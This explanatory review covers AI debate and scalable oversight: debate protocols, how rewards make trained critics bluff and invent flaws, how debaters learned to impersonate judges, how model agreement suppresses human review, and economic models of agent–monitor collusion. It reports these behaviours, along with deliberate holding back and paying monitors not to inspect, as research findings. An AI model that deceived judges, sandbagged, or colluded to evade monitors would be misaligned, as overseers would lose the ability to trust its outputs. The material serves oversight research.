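UK AISI wants developers to produce evidence that a model isn't missing out on large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One proposal is to stop training one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, Bob probably wasn't missing any much stronger objections. Another is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and check whether the best of them earn more than the debater does. UK AISI admits that nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably, and expects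 that it will require looking inside the models. The first proposal also seems to have a gap, because if Bob was deliberately holding back, it could keep doing so during the extra training.

UK AISI limits its safety case to work in which a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. In its example, a model does AI research in an offline data centre, and developers keep training it through debate while they use it. They run several more debates on each finished research paper and reset the data centre between tasks so that copies of the model can't build on one another's sabotage. Even then, copies might coordinate without communicating, because they share an underlying system and may make the same choices.

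### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debater may be sure an argument is wrong without knowing where. In one of Barnes and colleagues' puzzles, the debate was over which of two pipes would squirt water farther, and Beth played both sides. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She couldn't find the mistake in this argument when she played the honest debater. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

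In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes an argument long enough to hide a flaw that neither debater knows how to locate. Suppose a false claim rests on 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, and the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge. It needs ten correct guesses in a row to reach the bad step, so its chance of doing so is 1 in 1,024.

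The honest debater isn't avoiding a ruling in this case. It wants one and can't tell the judge what to rule on.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

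Suppose Alice has written a large piece of software with a bug that neither she nor Bob can find. In the older game, Bob would have had to find it. In the newer game, he can say that several parts of the code are unlikely to work, and Alice has to show that one of these estimates in particular is unreasonable. She could do this by supplying plenty of tests if the code were sound, but because she can't find the bug, she can't reliably tell which of Bob's doubts are mistaken.

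Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with about as much computation as she uses. An honest Alice can win only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. As a rough example, if a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true, it is 54% likely when each claim is 94% likely, but only 48% likely when each is 93% likely. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to rely on such an argument, and the protocol rejects it even if it is correct.

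So the protocol makes a missing objection less dangerous, but it discards some true answers. UK AISI, whose safety case relies on this protocol, describes it as safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the proof, because an error in their first definition of stability affected the main theorem.

A proof about ideal players doesn't show that training will produce them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models, on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They present it as a study of misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

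### How training changes concession

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested how rewarding a critic more for winning affects concessions. They first trained Alice without Bob. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and did not collapse afterwards. Training on the true answers, which the researchers withheld from the other runs, reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

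Bob conceded often at the start of training and rarely by the end. By then about three-quarters of Alice's answers were correct, so an honest critic would have conceded most of the time. Bob instead complained about steps she had skipped, sometimes with good reason, or quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. His default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned reward for every vote against Alice. He became equally combative whether or not his instructions asked for honesty.

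This reward removed honest concessions along with strategic ones. It also made objections less informative, because a judge can't learn much from the fact that a critic objected if the critic almost always does. The judge has to check whether the objection is correct, and judges are easy to sway. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they also prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

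The problem got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and restricting it to short verdicts. Bob then began to bluff and make up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues contrast their main result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. That outcome is good enough if people only want the answers, but bad if they also rely on the critic to tell them what is wrong.

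In preliminary runs, training with debates that could end in a draw did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse. One possible explanation is that a critic with a doubtful objection can accept a draw rather than risk losing, but a few early runs can't establish that.

Strong incentives to compete can also stop debaters from combining what they know. Young models two debaters who each hold part of the best answer. For example, each might get 10 if both contribute their part, 6 if both play safe and 2 if only one contributes, plus a bonus for playing safe by arguing its own side. With a bonus of 3, both contribute, because 10 is better than the 9 they would get by both playing safe. With a bonus of 5, the first debater plays safe, because the second will then do the same and each will get 11. Young suggests that combining knowledge may need weaker incentives to compete or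 a cooperative protocol.

### Free choice and assigned sides

In practice, a critic with Bob's incentives always argues the same side, regardless of its instructions. Many experiments assign sides explicitly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), two debaters argued for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Neither could end the dispute by agreeing, so the judge always heard a case against the wrong answer.

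In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave debaters much more freedom. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic decided whether to agree with its solution, and both could win. The study tested five pairs of debater and judge models, without further training, and compared debate with letting only the solver argue its case.

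In three of the pairs, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points. Judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. A critic that is free to agree can therefore be useful without inventing flaws.

The other two pairs showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. A critic's agreement is worth little if the critic is no more competent than the judge. It is also unclear whether a free critic would stay honest under training, because Bob in Kenton and colleagues' study also conceded freely at first.

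In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one statement from a pair for three turns of up to 100 words.

Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and just word it differently, so they required each debater to keep to a broader stance behind its statement. In one debate, for example, one side argued that US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, while the other said that the policy had only supported exploratory research. The second debater had to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed, and couldn't concede without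 breaking the rule.

The human judges were not experts, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of two statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Pooling several people's judgments after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

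These are real gains, but judges who had read a debate were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, and guessing would be wrong in half. The debate group also started about ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Among judges given no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about as good as guessing. Among judges instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose judges weaker than the debaters, so stronger judges might do better.

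Because concession was banned, one debater in each of these debates had to defend a false statement, probably knowing it was false. That is harmless in an experiment that only tests judges, but in training the same rule would reward a model for convincing people of things it knows to be untrue. OpenAI let debaters choose their answers for this reason.

The ban also hides useful information. If both copies of Claude knew that supersonic aircraft had flown, their agreement would have been good evidence for a judge who didn't, but the judge saw an evenly matched contest instead. Assigning sides can also distort comparisons. Carro and colleagues' adviser had to defend the false statement in half of its sessions, so its poor results don't show how people would do with an adviser that was free to say what it believed. Elasky and colleagues let their solver defend its own answer for this reason.

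In return, fixed sides prevent a wrong answer from winning just because both debaters accept it, provided that the right answer is one of the two on offer. Carro and colleagues could guarantee this because they wrote the statements themselves and knew which were true. For an open-ended task, such as planning an experiment, somebody would first have to supply a good alternative. Debaters with fixed sides can also share a false assumption that neither has reason to question. Two models that disagree about which drug works better might both rely on the same faulty measurement, and a rule against conceding the conclusion would not bring that fault to the judge's attention.

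## AI models that converge before a human looks

The judge in an AI debate hears the case even if one debater concedes most of it. But when a system refers an output to a human only if models disagree, anything that brings the models into agreement also prevents human review. Convergence, in which several models move towards one answer after reading each other's output, has this effect without deliberate coordination.

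### Why disagreement is a useful trigger

A person can notice that two models disagree without knowing the right answer. If the question has only one right answer, at least one of the models is wrong, and a human who looks will find an error. If the models agree, there may be no error to find.

How many errors this trigger catches depends on whether the models fail on the same questions. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

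1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂).

As before, p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and FA is the share of false claims that both accept. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, coverage is 90% if the errors are independent and zero if they overlap as much as possible.

Models can make the same errors before they communicate. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question in a set from a small open-weight model. All eight agreed from the start on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

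*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case involving a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. The two models gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

Separate votes therefore miss some errors. Discussion makes this worse, because the votes that follow it are no longer separate.

### What a consultation does to the votes

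In Nguyen and colleagues' medical study, the first votes were only the start of a procedure that imitates a meeting of specialists:

1. A model names three relevant specialists, such as a cardiologist.
2. Three copies of the model, one in each role, analyse the question separately and vote.
3. A coordinator, which is another call to the same model, summarises the three analyses in a few sentences.
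4. Each copy reads this report and the opening of its own analysis, then votes again.
5. A final call reads the new positions and picks the answer.

They ran this with three open-weight models on questions from the US medical licensing exam and from a Vietnamese benchmark. On the US exam, the share of questions with a unanimous vote rose from 56–90% before the report to 84–97% after it, depending on the model. The answers hardly improved. In every setting, the accuracy of the final answers was within 1.2 percentage points of that of a simple majority of the first votes.

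Nguyen and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well agreement picks out errors. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect. Agreement scored 62–69 among the first votes and 54–57 among the second votes.

A unanimous second vote can come from copies that agreed from the start or from copies that first split two to one. On the US exam, the final answer was right 81–94% of the time when the copies had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time when they had first split. A clinician who saw only the final tally would see three votes to none in both cases.

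Most lone dissenters adopted the majority's answer, and whether they were right made little difference. Dissenters with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong answer 59–72% of the time, while those with a wrong answer joined the majority 63–78% of the time.

Convergence weakens the signal because dissenters who are right switch almost as often as those who are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the second votes under different rules for the dissenters. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, the AUROC was 54–57, as in the real consultations. When only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed at 61–68, even with about as many unanimous votes as before.

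The practical problem is easiest to see with one of the models, Qwen3-32B, which got 16.7% of its final answers wrong on the US exam. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 such questions and its doctors can review 200.

| How the system picks 200 questions | Errors the doctors see | Errors among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Least agreement in the first votes | 85 | 82 |
| Least agreement in the second votes | 43 | 124 |
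| At random | 33 | 134 |

The doctors review 200 questions whether the selection happens before or after the consultation. Before it, about 188 of the 1,000 questions have a split vote, so real disagreements nearly fill the quota. Afterwards only about 32 do, and the system picks the other 168 at random from the unanimous ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the copies one another's full analyses instead of the coordinator's report. The AUROC on the Vietnamese questions still fell from 63 to 55, so a poor summary did not cause the drop. Wang and colleagues found a similar result in a system that looks up medical documents between rounds of voting, where final agreement scored 51. That result is partly due to the design, since their system stops as soon as all the answers match.

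The models in Nguyen and colleagues' study had at most 70 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Stronger models may be better at sticking with a right answer, but the study doesn't test that.

### Asking models to settle their differences

Other researchers want models to agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worry that a weak judge can't referee an argument between experts. They borrow from human mediation, in which the mediator helps two sides reach agreement without ruling on who is right.

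In Jiang and colleagues' protocol, two strong models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, the models talk for up to five turns. In each turn, they look for the crux (the premise or step the disagreement depends on), and each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the final answer. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary debates in which neither side could change its answer.

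The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which averaged about 20% on these graduate-level questions without help. They reached 62.1% after a collaborative discussion and 49.2% after a debate. Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models.

The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the two models had agreed on the right answer.

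Jiang and colleagues call an exchange an agreement trap when it ends with both models agreeing on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on about 37% of the questions and accepted nearly everything the models agreed on, so more than a third of the discussions must have ended in agreement traps.

The test included only the 620 questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. It left out questions that both models got right and questions that both got wrong, where discussion could have helped only if one of them found a new answer. The 62.1% is therefore a score for settling disputes between one right and one wrong answer, and is weak evidence of how the system would do on a whole exam.

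The stronger model in each pair held the right answer in 64.6% of these disputes on average, so a judge who always sided with it would have scored higher than the protocol. Because a judge may not know in practice which model is stronger, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with questions chosen so that each model was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the judges scored about 59% after collaboration and 42% after debate. The collaboration result is better evidence that the discussions helped, because always siding with the same model would have scored only about 50%.

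In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest of three judges but lost by about 3 points with the two stronger ones. A capable judge can learn from the arguments on both sides, but if the experts settle first, it sees the arguments for only one.

### Who gives way to whom

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would defeat both debate and collaboration. But collaboration seems more vulnerable than debate. A dishonest model in a collaborative discussion only has to persuade the other model, and then the judge hears no objection, whereas in a debate with fixed sides the honest model keeps objecting in front of the judge whatever the dishonest one does.

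Winning over the other model may not be hard. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each model kept or changed its answer in a turn, and whether the answer was right. Their counts give these rates:

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave way almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, and its pair with Claude mostly ended up with Claude's answer. Kimi K2 Thinking was the only one of the four models that defended right answers much more firmly than wrong ones, and its pair with GLM-4.6 got better results than the other pair.

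A human reviewer couldn't have used the models' stated confidence to tell when they had switched to a wrong answer. The reported calibration scores imply that GLM-4.6 claimed high confidence in at least 95% of its switches to a wrong answer and at least 95% of its switches to a right one.

### An answer and an alarm

Nguyen and colleagues' system and Jiang and colleagues' system use agreement for different purposes, which is why the first set of results seems to count against letting models confer and the second in favour of it. Jiang and colleagues' judge has to answer every question and can't pass any to someone else. An answer that two experts agree on greatly helps a judge who gets 20% right alone, even if that answer is wrong a third of the time. The doctors in the earlier example only need to know which 200 to open.

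Jiang and colleagues' data show how agreement between models can keep wrong answers from reaching a human. All 619 of the discussions they completed with GPT-4o-mini as judge began with a disagreement, so a system that referred questions to a human whenever the models' first answers differed would have referred every one. If the system instead waited for the discussion to end and referred only the remaining disagreements, it would have referred 12, and about 220 of the other 607 questions would have had wrong answers.

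Reviewing all 619 would be expensive, and a human without special knowledge might do worse than the models on graduate-level physics. Letting the models settle the matter is probably the better choice when no competent reviewer is available, but it hides the questions that a competent reviewer should see if there is one.

Ignoring what models learn from each other would also be a mistake. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) analysed 6,925 debates, each between three copies of one model. In 253 of them, an initially correct majority became a wrong one. They found that keeping the first vote and ignoring the debate would have prevented 251 of these errors, but would also have lost 804 cases in which debate turned a wrong majority into a right one. Keeping the first vote would be better only if an error introduced by debate were at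 least 3.2 times as bad as an error left uncorrected.

These results apply to the choice of answer. A system can take its answer from the votes after discussion and still use the votes before discussion to decide whether a human should review it. Nguyen and colleagues' first row, with 82 missed errors, comes from this combination, since they ranked the final answers by the votes before discussion.

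Researchers still disagree about how much discussion improves answers. Li and colleagues' figures imply a gain of about 8 percentage points over the first vote. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no gain, and on the US exam their consultations scored 0.9 to 4.4 points lower than a vote among five independent samples from the same model. The two studies used different models, questions and numbers of rounds.

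### Conceding against a better answer

A model that drops a correct answer after reading two other models' responses may have found their reasoning persuasive, or it may be going along with them for no good reason. People hope that discussion works through persuasion, and several studies have tried to distinguish the two.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with having each model reconsider its answer alone. Each team had ten copies of a small model and answered hard mathematics and science questions. In debate, copies adopted the team's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Teams often voted for a wrong answer when one of their copies had the right one, which lowered accuracy by 32.3 percentage points in the worst setting. Copies that reconsidered alone did at least as well as the debaters, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units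 of text that models read and write. Li and colleagues found the opposite with models in reasoning mode, which gave fewer right answers after revising privately than after debating.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute the problem to sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with other models. They had GPT-5-mini read debates and score each debater from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echo. Across their settings on common-sense questions, these scores correlated very strongly (0.902) with how often debaters abandoned right answers. The correlation is less impressive because the two measures partly record the same behaviour. The scoring instructions told GPT-5-mini to look for debaters who changed their answers to match others.

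Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They showed each of twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers and counted how often it dropped its own earlier answer for theirs. The models switched 13.3% of the time on average, and 6.7% when they reasoned step by step.

Soffer and colleagues then told the model that it belonged to Group Blue and that its peers belonged to either Group Blue or Group Green, without explaining the groups. Conformity rose to 16.4% with Blue peers and fell to 4.2% with Green ones. The labels gave no information about who was right, so at least some of the switching was not a response to evidence. Reasoning step by step removed most of the effect.

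None of this shows that a model still has its better answer when it concedes. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for evidence of this in twelve open-weight models by studying their attention heads, small components that move information between parts of a text. In each model, many of the heads most active in telling true statements from false ones were also among the most active when a user stated a false belief. The models detected the error in much the same way in both situations but sometimes still agreed with the user.

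Pandey then switched off the shared heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B. The rate at which it agreed with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on plain factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help the model disagree with a user's false beliefs more than they help it judge facts correctly.

Pandey studied deference to users, which training may have rewarded directly. Soffer and colleagues' results suggest that models might override themselves in the same way for other models, since conformity was 17.4% when the labels described the peers as AI assistants like the model and 11.8% when the labels described them as human.

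Even then, the models may not be avoiding a ruling on purpose. These experiments can't show whether they are, because none of them varied the consequences of human review for the model. A habit of agreeing, learned in training, explains the results well enough. Better training or step-by-step reasoning might reduce this habit, but a model with a reason to avoid review could learn to look independent.

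If the error signal survives inside the model, a monitor might be able to detect it. Gorbett and colleagues trained detectors on models' internal activity to find false claims that two models had both accepted. The best detector scored an AUROC of 82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but detectors scored only 64 to 66 on new kinds, about as good as the first votes in the medical study. The method also requires access to the models' internals.

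### Different models and appointed dissenters

The obvious remedy is to use different models. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on the Vietnamese questions by giving the three roles to Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Three copies of Qwen3-32B | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous before consultation | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| Accuracy when unanimous before | 79.8% | 86.3% |
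| Unanimous after consultation | 94.9% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy when unanimous after | 72.7% | 73.5% |

Before the models conferred, the diverse group agreed less often, and their agreement was more informative. Conferring removed nearly all of that advantage, and the AUROC fell from 68 to 57. Most of the new agreement came from the smallest model, which followed the two larger ones. This raised the accuracy of its own votes from 47.5% to 63.1%, but a weak model that copies better ones no longer acts as a check on them.

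Using different models also takes more of reviewers' time. If a system referred every question on which the models initially disagreed, it would send about 60% of questions to a human with the three different models, compared with 28% with the three copies.

Another idea is to include a dissenter. Soffer and colleagues recount that in Solomon Asch's experiments on people, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. They added such an ally to their own tests. When the majority and the ally both belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.4%, almost the same as the 16.7% without an ally. When the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. A dissenter from another company's model family could therefore increase conformity if the others know where it comes from, although step-by-step reasoning again suppressed most of these effects.

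Yao and colleagues gave debaters instructions on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to "peacemaker", which seeks harmony. Teams of peacemakers did worst and the best teams usually mixed the two roles, but the gains were small. In debates between two copies of Qwen3-32B on common-sense questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across combinations. When Qwen debated Llama on the same questions, two troublemakers did best.

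Yao and colleagues' measure of success also undervalues troublemakers for the purpose of referral. They count a debate as a failure if a debater starts with the right answer and the debaters still disagree at the end. When a human is available to step in, continued disagreement is a good outcome because it brings the human in.

Wang and colleagues use dissent to test an existing agreement among a model's answers. When all eight sampled answers agree, their system searches medical texts for evidence against them. The model then answers eight more times with that evidence in view, under instructions to play devil's advocate that allow but don't require it to change its answer. The agreed answer flipped 14.0–26.5% of the time when it was wrong and 3.3–5.5% of the time when it was right.

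If a system referred every answer that flipped when challenged, then at the midpoints of both ranges, 1,000 unanimous answers containing 134 errors would produce about 65 referrals, of which 27 would be errors. Errors would be about three times as common among the referrals as among unanimous answers generally. But the other 107 errors would not flip, so they would not be referred.

Wang and colleagues combine this test with a check on whether the eight explanations support one another, on the theory that samples sharing a misconception will produce different justifications for it. Using both, their system answered 55% of the unanimous questions itself, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Per 1,000 unanimous answers, it would accept about 50 errors, compared with 134 if every answer were accepted. This is a real improvement, but the system would also refer about 450 questions, which takes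 up much of the time that unanimity was supposed to save.

### Voting before talking

Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the votes that models cast before any exchange and basing referral on those votes. The Delphi method follows the same principle by collecting human experts' judgements independently before giving them any feedback. This adds almost no work in a system that already holds a consultation, since designers only have to keep the first votes. If a system also keeps the votes cast after the exchange, a change in any model's vote can serve as a sign of error, with an AUROC of 64–67 on the US exam.

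It can even save money. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that stops when the first three votes agree and holds the consultation only when they don't. Its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure's, and it needed 4.5 to 7 model calls per question instead of nine.

Dropping the roles and the meeting may be better still. Agreement among five independent samples from one model scored 74–78 on the US exam, the best signal in the study. Nguyen and colleagues found that a system that consulted only when fewer than four of the five samples agreed was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than one that consulted on every question. But on the US exam it was no more accurate than taking the most common of the five answers.

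None of these signals helps with errors that the models share from the start. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no answer key. The system asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and the system can refer the question for human review even though they agreed. The test misses wrong answers that don't contradict each other. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are as consistent as correct ones, and only a person who reviews undisputed answers will find the error.

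## Collusion between agents and their monitors

Collusion is coordination between parties meant to check each other, against the interest of the one they report to. A monitor that has found a flaw may keep quiet if the agent it watches can make silence worthwhile. This differs from two models making the same mistake, since neither then has a flaw to report. Collusion resembles a settlement that prevents a precedent, in which one side pays the other to drop the matter and the judge never learns that there was anything to decide.

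### When silence pays

The standard economic model, from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), is a hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer tests a sample. The factory's owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the owner could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner could get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie. The owner would then cut the worker's pay for each fault in the sample. But if the two can make hidden payments, the worker can give the engineer part of the pay that would have been cut in return for a clean report. In this extreme case the reports are worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

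A simple condition captures the problem. Suppose the agent gains B if a flaw stays hidden, and a fraction k of anything it gives up reaches the monitor. The rest is lost because secret favours are awkward to arrange. If the monitor earns R for reporting, both can gain from silence whenever

kB > R.

Suppose avoiding a report is worth $10,000 to the agent (B), 60% of what the agent spends on a bribe reaches the monitor (k), and the monitor earns $2,000 for reporting (R). The agent can then get up to $6,000 to the monitor, three times the reward for reporting. Any bribe that costs the agent between $3,333 and $10,000 leaves both the agent and the monitor better off. To prevent the deal, the principal can raise R above $6,000, lower B below $3,333 or lower k below 20%.

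Raising R is the obvious remedy, but it gives the monitor a reason to invent flaws, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when the judge was weak. A monitor that can invent flaws can also threaten an honest agent with a false report. Early models of collusion excluded both possibilities by assuming that a supervisor could hide evidence but not forge it.

Lowering B is hard because it includes the punishment the agent escapes. Suppose the $10,000 consists of a $4,000 bonus and a $6,000 penalty. If the principal doubles the penalty to deter bad work, B rises to $16,000, and the monitor now needs more than $9,600 to stay honest. A harsher penalty therefore makes silence more attractive to the monitor unless its reward rises too. If the monitor receives the whole penalty, any penalty above $6,000 keeps it honest. Otherwise the principal may have to settle for weak incentives. Tirole suggests this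 is one reason real organisations use much milder rewards and punishments than economic theory recommends.

A ban on cash may not reduce k much because, as Tirole observes, most hidden payments aren't money. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet workshop, and a defence contractor may later hire the official who dealt with it. Even if the principal notices the favour, it may be unable to prove what the favour was for, since the contractor can say that the official is talented. Tirole's evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes from studies of French workplaces and American defence procurement.

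### Paying a monitor not to look

An agent can also pay the monitor to stop inspecting, so there is never any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this form of collusion to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore it if the cost of monitoring is low and monitoring is likely to produce evidence.

The simple condition suggests why. Let q be the chance that an inspection finds a flaw and e the cost of inspecting. A monitor that doesn't look gives up an expected reward of qR but saves e, while the agent's expected gain is qB. Not looking therefore pays when

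kB > R − e/q.

Suppose the principal has raised R to $6,500, which is enough to stop a monitor from hiding a flaw it has already found. If an inspection costs $100 and finds a flaw half the time, the right-hand side is $6,300, and the monitor still prefers to inspect. If an inspection finds a flaw only one time in ten, the right-hand side falls to $5,500. The agent can then pay the monitor not to inspect for less than it would have to pay it to hide a flaw. This matters for AI systems that rarely do anything wrong, because a monitor may inspect many outputs for each flaw it finds.

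The fraction k may also change when the principal changes the monitor's pay. Faure-Grimaud et al. (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, link k to the supervisor's risk aversion. They warn that predictions from models with a fixed k hold only if the efficiency of collusion does not change with other conditions. A principal who calculates the necessary R from the current k could therefore choose the wrong R.

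### When to tolerate collusion

From the late 1990s, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied colluders who also keep secrets from each other. For example, an agent that alone knows its costs may claim it can't afford the monitor's price, and some deals then fail. Laffont and Martimort treat the bargain as if a mediator who knew neither side's secrets had arranged it. The principal can work out what deal such a mediator would propose and write a contract that already gives both sides as much. The contract is then collusion-proof, because the agent and monitor can't gain from a side deal.

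In these models, the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts. Later work in the same tradition found that a supervisor remains useful as long as the agent has private information that the supervisor lacks. This is more hopeful than Tirole's example of the worthless engineer, though the principal still has to pay something to prevent collusion.

Preventing all collusion can cost more than it saves if the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose a monitor wrongly finds a flaw in 10% of sound work. An agent that has done its job properly can pay the monitor to drop the false finding. If the principal blocks such deals, careful agents face a 10% risk of an undeserved penalty and will want higher pay to accept it. Tolerating the deals saves this extra pay, but it also lets careless agents pay the monitor to drop accurate findings.

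The saving justifies allowing bribes only if the monitor is moderately accurate, because a very accurate monitor makes few false findings for a bribe to correct, and a very inaccurate one isn't worth employing. Even then, a right of appeal seems better, since it could correct the same mistakes without protecting careless work. But somebody would have to hear the appeals, and the principal hired a monitor to avoid that work.

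### Contracts that reward betrayal

Two parties that do the same work can also act as each other's monitors. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, consider a client that pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and accepts the result if their answers match. The client lacks the resources to repeat the work. If the providers agree on a plausible wrong answer, both save the cost of computing and the client never finds out.

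Dong and colleagues' remedy first requires each cloud to pay a deposit before it gets the job. A cloud caught cheating loses its deposit. If the two clouds' answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. If only one cloud was right, it receives the other's deposit, minus the third party's fee. The contract is a blockchain program that makes these payments automatically.

Suppose the job pays each cloud $100 and costs $80 to do properly. The third party charges $250, and the deposit is $400. One cloud's profit then depends on both clouds' choices:

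| | Other cloud computes correctly | Other cloud sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute correctly | $20 | $170 |
| Send the agreed wrong answer | −$400 | $100 |

Both clouds would make $100 by colluding and $20 by being honest. But each does better by computing correctly, whatever the other does. A cloud that proposes collusion could be setting a trap, so neither has reason to trust the other. The result holds as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the third party's fee, which is $330 here.

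The clouds can get round this if they can make binding promises to each other. Dong and colleagues describe a secret contract that does this. The ringleader, which starts the collusion, pays the follower a bribe smaller than the cost of computing. Both also put down a second deposit, which a cloud loses if it alone breaks the agreement. With a bribe of $40 and a second deposit of $600, the ringleader makes $60 and the follower makes $140 if both keep to the agreement. A follower that signs and then computes correctly loses $430.

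The client could offer a larger reward for correct answers, but the clouds could respond with a larger deposit. Dong and colleagues instead have the client forgive the first cloud that reports the collusion. The steps are:

1. The ringleader signs the secret contract.
2. Before signing it too, the follower reports the plan to the client and pays a deposit against false reports.
3. The follower signs, sends the agreed wrong answer in the main contract, and gives the client the correct answer separately.
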